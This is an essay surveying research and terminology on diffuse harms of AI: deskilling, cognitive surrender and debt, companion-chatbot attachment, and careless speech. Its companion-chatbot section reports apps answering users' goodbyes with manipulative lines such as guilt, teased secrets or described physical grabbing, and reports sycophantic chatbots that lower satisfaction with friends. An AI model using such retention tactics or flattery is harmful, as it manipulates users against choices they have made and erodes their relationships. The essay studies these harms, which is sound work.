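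Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to reduce the harm without withholding answers. In their experiment, 704 people worked on fraction problems, most of them with an assistant that gave full solutions on request. Between problems, some saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of solving a later problem unaided by 51%. If someone had a 50% chance of doing each without feedback, those chances would become about 32% and 60% with it. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect.

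Maier and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, so their study is better evidence than the comparison between people who chose hints and people who chose answers. Shen and Tamkin's comparison has the same weakness, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and its groups were also tiny. The seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%.

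### When losing a skill is a fair price

People have given up skills for better tools before, and they seldom want those skills back. The Week quotes an argument from The Atlantic that literacy weakened memorization and calculators weakened mental arithmetic, but that both let people do more.

The gains from medical AI can also be larger than the losses. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. That gain of 12.5 percentage points is about twice the 6-point loss in the Polish study. If both figures applied to the same hospital, its patients would be better off overall as long as AI was available for at least a third of procedures. However, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI did not help experienced doctors detect more polyps. If that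 is typical, better detection would not make up for any skill these doctors lost.

The argument is convincing for many skills, but it fails in two situations. One is when the tool is unavailable, since a doctor may move to a hospital without it, or it may break down mid-shift.

Losing a skill also matters when people need it to check the tool. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, so its owner can safely forget long division. A programmer who relies on AI for code may still have to find its mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. Cottingham (2026) reports a proposal that medical students who rely on AI may also fail to learn when to trust its answers and when to verify them. AI will make fewer mistakes as it improves, but people will therefore get less practice at catching them.

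The history of calculators offers only limited reassurance about AI. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that early fears about calculators proved unfounded, and that schools adapted to preserve students' core skills. Any loss of skill was acceptable partly because teachers worked to limit it. The paper also notes a concern that the comparison is imperfect, because AI increasingly takes over judgement and interpretation as well as calculation.

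### An old word and a new one

"Deskilling" became a common term in labour studies after Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that employers split skilled trades into simple tasks to pay workers less and control them more closely. In this sense, the job loses its skill, and the worker may lose only the chance to use hers. A weaver whose employer moves her to minding a power loom still knows how to weave. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* uses the word in a similar way when it mentions the scribes the printing press put out of work.

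Doctors now use "deskilling" to mean a person's loss of ability, whereas the older meaning is a reduction in the skill a job requires. A company that replaces its translators with cheaper proofreaders of AI output has deskilled the job, even if every translator is as good as ever. The Polish doctors kept the same job and may have become worse at it. When a job is deskilled, the employer is clearly at fault, but workers who lose ability can seem to be at fault for getting rusty. If the newer meaning replaces the older one, workers could lose a useful word for something employers do to them, which would be a mild case of what Morgan calls hermeneutical disarmament.

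The main weakness of "deskilling" is its double meaning, but it still meets the five conditions better than any of the names for preference shaping or homogenization. People recognise the harm. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Researchers can measure the harm by testing people's unaided performance before and after a period of using AI, and comparing them with a group that doesn't use it. Hospitals also have an obvious reason to want to know about it.

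The term "never-skilling" is much newer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing it together with "mis-skilling", which means learning something wrong from an AI's errors. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports that a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used similar terms for medical trainees.

*AI In Dental Education* reserves "never skilled" for students who progress through training without becoming able to reason independently, because AI has repeatedly done the thinking for them. One might object that English already has plenty of words for failure to learn. The narrower term is still useful because it draws attention to the school that let the student pass, whereas "failure to learn" tends to blame the student.

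The two harms also need different tests and remedies. Researchers can compare a deskilled doctor with the same doctor five years ago. They have to compare a never-skilled doctor with doctors who trained without AI, who will become hard to find. An expert may only need regular practice, while a beginner still has to learn the skill. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they are competent without it. A medical school that adopted such a rule would need a word for the harm it was trying to prevent. Rismanchian and colleagues' term for their students' behaviour, cognitive surrender, would not fit because it describes how students use AI, not what they fail to learn.

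These are good reasons for never-skilling to have its own name, but "never" is an exaggeration. Shen and Tamkin's programmers failed to master a library in 35 minutes and could presumably learn it later. None of these studies followed trainees long enough to show that anyone permanently missed out on a skill. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of opportunities to acquire skills. That term is more accurate, but parents and junior programmers are unlikely to use it.

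## Do cognitive offloading, cognitive debt and cognitive surrender name different things?

The three terms have different definitions. Cognitive offloading is a way of using a tool, cognitive surrender is a way of accepting an answer, and cognitive debt is a harm that builds up over time. They are hard to distinguish in practice because writers use them loosely and the main experiments on surrender cannot reliably separate it from offloading.

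### Three definitions

Cognitive offloading means using an external aid to reduce the mental effort of a task. The psychologists Risko and Gilbert gave the standard account of it in 2016. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) gives notes, reminders and calculators as examples. Most offloading of this kind is harmless or useful.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) applied the term "cognitive debt" to the use of AI for writing. Its definition, as reported in Tec de Monterrey's *Generative AI*, is roughly a condition in which repeated reliance on systems such as language models replaces the effort of independent thinking. The condition is called a debt because the person benefits now and is worse off later.

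Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often call these System 1 and System 2, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, outside the brain.

Suppose a woman must choose between a pension paid monthly and a single lump sum. If she asks an assistant what the lump sum would earn at 4% interest and then weighs the options herself, she is offloading. If she asks which to take and follows the answer without considering the reasons, she has surrendered. If she handles money this way for ten years and can no longer judge such a choice, she has a cognitive debt.

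Of the three, only cognitive debt is a diffuse harm. Surrender can happen in one conversation and may not be a harm, since Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is better than you can be sensible. Surrender also differs from offloading only if offloading is defined narrowly. Risko and Gilbert's definition of offloading seems to cover both cases, because the woman saves mental effort either way. Shaw and Nave limit offloading to delegating a specific task while your own reasoning stays active.

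### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. ČT24's *Lidé kapitulují před AI, varuje výzkum před dalekosáhlými dopady* gives an example. If five AIs write five programs in five minutes, how long would 100 AIs take to write 100 programs? Most people think of 100 minutes first, but the answer is five.

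In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside the questions. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if the answer was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Press reports often omit that these rates cover only the questions on which people consulted the assistant. For example, Constantin (2026) says in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. The figure is about 42% if we include the questions on which people didn't consult the assistant.

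The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. They did worse, but there was no reliable evidence that they became less able to tell good advice from bad. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people without incentives or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often. (The paper's total of 1,372 participants includes a small online group that repeated the first experiment.)

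### Surrender or reasonable trust?

The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly, including those on which they chose not to consult the assistant.

| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

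People clearly gave worse answers when the assistant was wrong. But it was right about half the time, and in the first experiment people averaged 51% with it (71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong), compared with 46% alone. The assistant also helped people in the third experiment who had no incentives. Only those who were trying hard did no better, scoring 63.3% with the assistant and 64.2% without. So deferring to the assistant was not an obviously bad policy for most people, even though it was far less reliable than they would normally expect on short puzzles.

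The assistant's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who thought "100 minutes" and then got the same answer from the assistant counts as having surrendered, though the assistant only confirmed a mistake. In the first experiment, the assistant's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, while people adopted them on 42% of questions. This suggests that only about a third of the adopted errors replaced an answer the person would have got right.

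The scoring adds to the problem because surrender is defined by a lack of scrutiny, but Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people followed the assistant's advice. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, following it counted as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly counted as offloading. Across all the studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender by this measure and 19.7% were offloading. A person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would still count as surrendering. It is also odd to count rejecting a tool's answer as offloading, when the standard example of offloading is someone who uses a calculator and accepts the result.

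The third experiment is the best evidence that people trusted the assistant too much. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people defer because they think the assistant is accurate, telling them about its mistakes should make them defer less. It did, but people who got feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They had seen very little evidence by then, because the assistant was available for only six questions and they did not always ask it. The experiment also combined money with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped.

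The results on confidence are more worrying. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% among people with the assistant and 65.3% among people without it. Some of that increase was justified, since people with the assistant also got more answers right. But their confidence was higher by about 12 percentage points and their accuracy by only 5 or 6, so they were more overconfident.

A different design could separate harmful deference from reasonable trust by recording people's own answers before they see the advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did this with teams answering quiz questions, and counted over-reliance only when people who were initially right adopted a wrong answer. That happened in 1.7% of such cases, while teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. But asking for an answer first makes people think, which may prevent the behavior Shaw and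 Nave wanted to study.

Researchers could also use an assistant that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice in one condition and 35.4% in another. On Shaw and Nave's measure, those in the second condition would look more prone to surrender. But they also accepted more of the correct advice and made about 67% of decisions correctly, compared with 62% in the first condition.

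### Is it just automation bias?

Psychologists have studied this sort of deference since the 1990s under the name "automation bias". The term covers errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system did not alert them. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covering aviation, medicine and the military defined the bias as a tendency to adopt automated advice without independent verification. That definition is very close to "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny".

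Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias concerns specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the AI, in which people stop deliberating altogether. This distinction may have merit. A bias is by definition a mistake, so "automation bias" does not cover somebody who unthinkingly accepts correct answers. An AI assistant also gives advice on almost any subject, unlike a cockpit alarm. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that people who surrender adopt the AI's decision as their own without recognising that they have handed it over.

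The last point would be the most important difference, but the experiments did not test it. They measured how confident people were, not whether people believed they had worked out the answers themselves. The errors they measured were mostly errors of commission. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a 2012 review proposed a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases where wrong output overrides a correct first judgment. For now, "automation bias" describes the experimental results adequately, and "cognitive surrender" is a hypothesis about what explains them.

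### Fifty-four essay writers

Kosmyna and colleagues recruited 54 people to write essays while wearing an EEG headset, which records electrical activity in the brain. In each of three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Eighteen people from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups returned for a fourth session, in which the two groups swapped conditions.

ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from what they had submitted minutes earlier. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users also had weaker connectivity in some frequency bands than the group without tools had in its later sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that heavy use probably reduces learning.

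The fourth session of the study by Kosmyna and colleagues is its only direct test of cognitive debt, because only then did the ChatGPT users have to write without help. But this was their first unaided essay, and they were compared with people who had already written two or three. In the paper's results table, the former ChatGPT users had stronger brain connectivity than the unaided group had in its own first session. That looks more like a lack of practice than lasting harm, though familiar essay topics may also have affected the result.

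In *Comment on* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues raise several other problems with the study. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some results about particular essay topics rested on two to four essays per group. The study reports up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how it corrected for running so many. Weaker connectivity also does not necessarily mean less thinking.

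Their most useful objection is that people in the search engine group could quote from their essays as well as people without tools could. If delegating work to a tool creates debt, the search engine group should have shown some of it. The difficulty with quoting may arise simply because people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted.

The press treated the findings as much firmer than this. The Decoder ran the headline *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "damage" or even "harm". Researchers misread the study too. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) wrongly says that every participant both wrote essays and programmed under all three conditions. But journalists were not entirely to blame, since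 the paper's abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" over four months, and "debt" implies a later harm that nobody had yet shown.

### A debt that belongs to a team

Software engineers use "cognitive debt" for something else. They have talked about "technical debt" since 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared releasing immature code to borrowing money. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team that built a product quickly and got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things. The students blamed messy code, but the bigger problem was that none of them could explain how the parts fitted together or why they had made certain decisions. Storey calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt and distinguishes it from Kosmyna's use of the term.

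Either kind of debt can exist without the other. If five programmers let an AI write a payment system that none of them reads closely, the team has a large debt, even though each of them can think as well as ever. Conversely, a programmer who can no longer reason without AI may work on a system that her colleagues understand thoroughly. The remedies also differ. The five programmers could take turns explaining the code to each other, while the programmer who depends on AI needs practice working without it.

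The terminology is still unsettled. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 practitioner sources, such as blog posts and company articles, and found the concept "loosely defined". Their own working definition of cognitive debt covers both individuals and groups, although they note that recent research sensibly uses "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for groups. Many of the practitioner accounts they found were responses to a single post by Storey, so the term may have fewer independent users than the amount of discussion suggests. The economic model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) applies the term to individuals, defines the debt as work they could not reproduce, verify or correct, and treats their unaided ability as a separate quantity.

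Storey suggests that surrender causes debt, because a team that accepts code without scrutiny gradually stops understanding its system. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, similarly compares each act of surrender to a small loan. This is plausible, and it would give each term a distinct meaning. But Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven puzzles in a single session, so their results cannot show that surrender leads to a lasting loss of understanding.

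### How "cognitive surrender" spread

Shaw and Nave's manuscript is dated 11 January 2026. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge discussed it in February, and Storey used the term in March. ČT24, Czech public television's news service, credits Ars Technica journalist Kyle Orland with bringing the term to a wider public. Hackaday's *Reverse-Engineering Human Cognition And Decision Making In A Modern Age* (2026) introduced it to hobbyist engineers in April, and Osmani's post introduced it to professional programmers in May. By autumn it was appearing in papers on other subjects, such as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

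This is a wide range of users for a term less than a year old, but they do not all mean the same thing:

- Nave's standard example of offloading is using a calculator. For Hackaday, anyone who accepts a calculator's result without a second thought has surrendered.
- Nave says people do not notice that they have handed over the decision. Storey says they may do it on purpose.
- Liu (2026), in *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, applies the term to a danger facing the whole of society.
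- Okezone's *Mengenal Fenomena Cognitive Surrender, saat Seseorang Lebih Percaya AI ketimbang Pikiran Sendiri* (2026), an Indonesian lifestyle article, quotes a doctor who connects it with a weakening of the brain, which Shaw and Nave did not measure.

Close variants of "cognitive surrender" include "autonomy surrender", used in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), and "cognitive agency surrender", used in a 2026 paper of that name. Other writers prefer competing terms with different emphases. "Metacognitive laziness" emphasises a failure to monitor one's own thinking, "brain fry" emphasises mental exhaustion, and "enfeeblement" emphasises a society's dependence on machines.

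Of the five conditions for a lasting name, "cognitive surrender" fully meets only the first, a recognisable case. Osmani describes approving a 600-line code change after glancing at the variable names and seeing that the tests had passed, a situation many programmers will recognise. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave says the experiments provide "a very clear method" of measuring surrender. Other laboratories can repeat the method, but it is only a partial measure because it does not separate surrender from reasonable trust.

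"Cognitive surrender" has a weaker link to a familiar wrong. "Surrender" sounds bad, but it suggests that the user gave up, and people who blame themselves are less likely to complain. Blaming the user may also be unfair. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students tended to hand decisions to AI when they faced unfamiliar tools and deadlines they did not control. Some took those decisions back after their teachers relaxed the deadlines and taught them how to work with AI.

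The term is weakest on how much it differs from existing words and on whether institutions need it, mainly because "automation bias" already exists. The European Union's AI Act uses "automation bias" in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, so a regulator who wants to stop a doctor or a benefits official from approving an AI's recommendation without reading it does not need a new word.

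## Which harms of companion chatbots do existing words miss?

Companion chatbots may harm people in at least five ways:

- Emotional dependence, in which a user feels a need for the chatbot and is distressed without it.
- Displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people.
- Changed expectations, in which friends come to seem less satisfying by comparison.
- Pressure to stay, in which an app makes it awkward to end a conversation.
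- Grief, when a company alters or withdraws a companion.

Existing words describe the first, second and fourth fairly well. They mostly miss the changed expectations and the grief.

### Wanting it more, liking it less

People can keep wanting an experience that they enjoy less and less, as some gamblers do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with chatbots. In the trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the model's warmth by adding λ × *v* to its internal activity, where *v* is a pattern that makes the model act as if it is seeking a relationship. They used five values of λ, from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it joke, confide and claim to have had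 experiences.

In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet over the month, people were about 6 points sadder when their conversations with the warmer versions ended, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Sadness also rose among people with the colder versions, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Some of this sadness may be ordinary regret at the end of a routine.

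Kirk and colleagues sorted people into four groups by whether they liked the AI more or less than before and whether they wanted it more or less, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Chance alone would put about a quarter of people in each group, so comparing versions of the AI is more informative than this figure. The warmer versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal rather than political.

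None of this detectably affected people's emotional health. The estimated effect of warmth was 0.00 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.05. People who discussed emotional topics, though, ended the month slightly worse off (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person a format (text or one of two voices) and a kind of topic. Most people were barely dependent, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week. Those who talked longest each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But people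 chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations.

For a given amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less dependent than people with a text chatbot. That comparison probably makes voice look better than it is, because the more expressive voice also led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text.

Severe dependence may be concentrated in a few people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most users whose conversations they analysed treated ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges. If that pattern is typical, researchers can find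 dependence by studying the heaviest users.

Dependence describes the user's state and doesn't by itself show that anyone did wrong. A widower who leans on a chatbot for a few months may be dependent and better off. The company is harder to excuse if it built the product to produce attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at a moderate warmth of about λ = 0.5, and they estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28. Companies could approach the peak unintentionally by training models on what people like in a single conversation.

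### Do people see less of their friends?

Someone who has already talked a problem through has less reason to phone a friend about it. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable chatbot or a neutral one. Those who used the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). If this led them to call their friends less, the friends would lose something too, but it would be odd to say that anybody had been wronged.

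Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.45 or more.

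The other trials also found little evidence of displacement:

| Trial | Amount of use | Compared with | Result for social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | About 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | No group without a chatbot | Socialising fell slightly overall, perhaps because of holidays or the season |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No detectable effect on social health |
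| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect on social health |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | A neutral chatbot | No detectable effect on time spent with others |

These results are only mildly reassuring, because few people would have to give up a friendship to spend ten minutes a day with a chatbot. A better test would recruit people who already spend hours with a companion chatbot and pay some of them to stop.

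Companions also have benefits. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier work in which talking to one relieved loneliness because people felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, though the benefit shrank over the month. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported better effects on their relationships, but their scores for social health were no better.

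Surveys that find users of companion chatbots to be lonely are weak evidence of harm, because lonely people are more likely to want a companion. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and 40% of them get a companion app, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 190 users, 120 are lonely, which is 63%. If the app then helps a quarter of those 120 stop being lonely, the share among users falls to 47%. That is still more than twice the 22% among non-users, so a survey would make a helpful app look harmful.

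### Friends who seem like hard work

The best evidence of a diffuse harm concerns what people expect from each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 people an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (*d* = 0.20).

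They did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. So friends may have been as understanding as before, but less satisfying in comparison with the chatbot. A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested another explanation, that an agreeable chatbot turns users against the people they complain about, and found no sign of this after one conversation.

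The satisfaction result was exploratory, and it compared two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show that the agreeable one left people less satisfied than no chatbot would have. Nobody could notice a drop of 0.19 points in their own life, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasted. Users also seem unlikely to avoid the agreeable chatbot. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one.

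Companion chatbots can damage a user's relationships with other people. "Dependence" does not describe this harm, because a user could come to find her sister tiresome without ever missing the chatbot. The sister is harmed too, though she would probably never guess the cause.

### An awkward goodbye

Pressure to stay in a conversation is the clearest case of misconduct by a company. De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-4o to play the user in 1,200 short conversations with six popular companion apps, and ended each with a goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbyes were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints at a secret or a selfie, and descriptions of grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave none, so a company can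 evidently avoid them.

The researchers then tried these tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted for 15 minutes and were told to say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of the people who kept talking, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

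An extra 82 seconds is trivial in one conversation, but over 200 conversations it would add up to about four and a half hours if the trick kept working, which is doubtful. It is unclear whether the companies asked for these replies. Several of the apps host user-created characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may produce such replies without being told to, though the company still decides whether to leave them in.

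This harm hardly needs a new name. De Freitas and colleagues call the tactic a conversational dark pattern, and the term fits well because the tactic interferes with a choice the user has already made.

### When the company changes the companion

A company can change a companion chatbot's personality overnight by changing its software. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users reported reactions like grief after the company removed erotic role-play. There is little other evidence. The closest to an experiment is the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, when 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two groups.

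Feinberg distinguishes harms from wrongs. A user who loses a companion chatbot may be harmed even if the company had a good reason for the change, such as protecting children. The user has a stronger claim to have been wronged if the company encouraged the attachment, charged for it, and then ended it without warning. The wrong is in how the company treats someone over whom it has an unusual kind of power.

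### Five borrowed names

"Emotional dependence" comes from the psychology of human relationships, where researchers have linked it to anxiety, depression and violence between partners. It fits the user's feelings well. But a chatbot is always available, while a human partner gets tired, has other plans and may leave, which usually limits how much anyone can rely on them. Fang and colleagues also note that dependent Replika users often believe the chatbot has needs they must meet, which sounds more like caretaking than dependence. And the word "dependence" suggests a weakness in the user, so it may lead people to blame themselves.

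"Addiction" implies a medical model, used for drugs and gambling, of compulsion and continued use despite harm. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses the word broadly for attachment to and dependence on AI, and found only two papers on the subject at leading AI conferences. The word is familiar, and it can lead to rules for sellers, as it did with tobacco and gambling. But the evidence fits it poorly so far. Kirk and colleagues point out that a larger dose of a drug typically deepens dependence, whereas their warmest model produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They also found no average harm to health, and suggest that the harm may be that heavy use crowds out healthier activities. The comparison with drugs also leaves out what a chatbot says to its user, such as begging them to stay.

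Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced "parasocial" in 1956 to describe television viewers who felt they knew a performer. The performer could not see them, so the relationship went one way. Kirk and colleagues apply the word to chatbots, but a chatbot answers each user individually and may remember what they said last week. The exchange therefore goes both ways, though the feelings are presumably still one-sided. The word also makes the attachment sound like a fan's crush, for which nobody is to blame.

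"Pseudo-intimacy" suggests the false friendliness of advertisers and broadcasters. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) uses the similar term "artificial intimacy" in its title. Both terms raise the question of deception, but a user who knows that Replika is software has not been deceived in any simple way. The user's side of the intimacy is also real. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average.

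The psychologist Pauline Boss developed the term "ambiguous loss" from work with the families of missing soldiers, and later applied it to dementia, in which a person is present but no longer seems to be the same person. The term also fits well when a companion keeps its name and face after an update but has a different personality. It fits less well when a company shuts an app down, because that loss is unambiguous. Its main weakness is that it leaves out the company's decision to change the companion, which, unlike dementia, the company chose and could often reverse.

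### What the laws call the harm

As of early December 2026, companion-chatbot laws are in force in at least New York, California, Hawaii and China. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists nine more American states whose laws take effect in 2027.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, the law requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. These duties do little to address harms that develop more slowly.

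California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 (Gluck, Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the bill aims to address "emotional manipulation risks", a term for what the chatbot does. In another analysis, the Legislature mentions users' "intense emotional dependency", which describes how the user feels. Hawaii's law is one of ten that add protections for minors, and Tobey and colleagues say these laws generally cover both manipulation and dependency.

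China's rules for "emotional interaction services" (Duball's translation in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*) took effect on 15 July 2026. They include anti-addiction measures and extra protection for minors and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that an earlier Chinese safety framework listed "addiction and dependence" among the risks. Just Security argues that the United States should likewise treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages, since state laws there concentrate on children and suicide.

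The next American laws regulate companions' behaviour more closely. From January 2027, Washington will restrict "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, which IAPP says include asking for gifts to maintain the relationship. A second New York law will ban twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. One is "flattery or sycophancy", which The Indian Express says the law does not define, so a court may have to decide what counts, a question researchers have not settled. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Gluck's concern that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

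None of the four principles that Tobey and colleagues find in the twelve state laws deals with the loss of a companion. New York's second law could even cause some losses, because it will bar companion chatbots from using personal matters that a minor disclosed in an earlier session. Some teenagers may find in January that their companion can no longer draw on what they told it before.

"Emotional dependence" is the most likely of the five names to last. People can recognise a case, researchers have a scale for it, and legislators need a term. It still fails one condition, because it isn't clearly distinct from related terms. Fang and colleagues use it for a user's need for a chatbot. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, Oregon's law requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, which seems to mean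 pretending to need the child. The name would be more useful if researchers and legislators kept it for the user's state and called the company's conduct manipulation.

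## Does "careless speech" describe the harm of many small untruths?

The term "careless speech" describes the untruths better than the harm. Researchers have counted the many small errors and unsupported claims in AI answers in several ways, but nobody has yet established that these errors and claims leave the public knowing less.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, includes a typical case from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that often appear above Google's search results. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, an Overview gave 1987, though the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one did not give the date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. A one-year error about a museum hurts almost nobody, so any serious harm must come from many such errors adding up.

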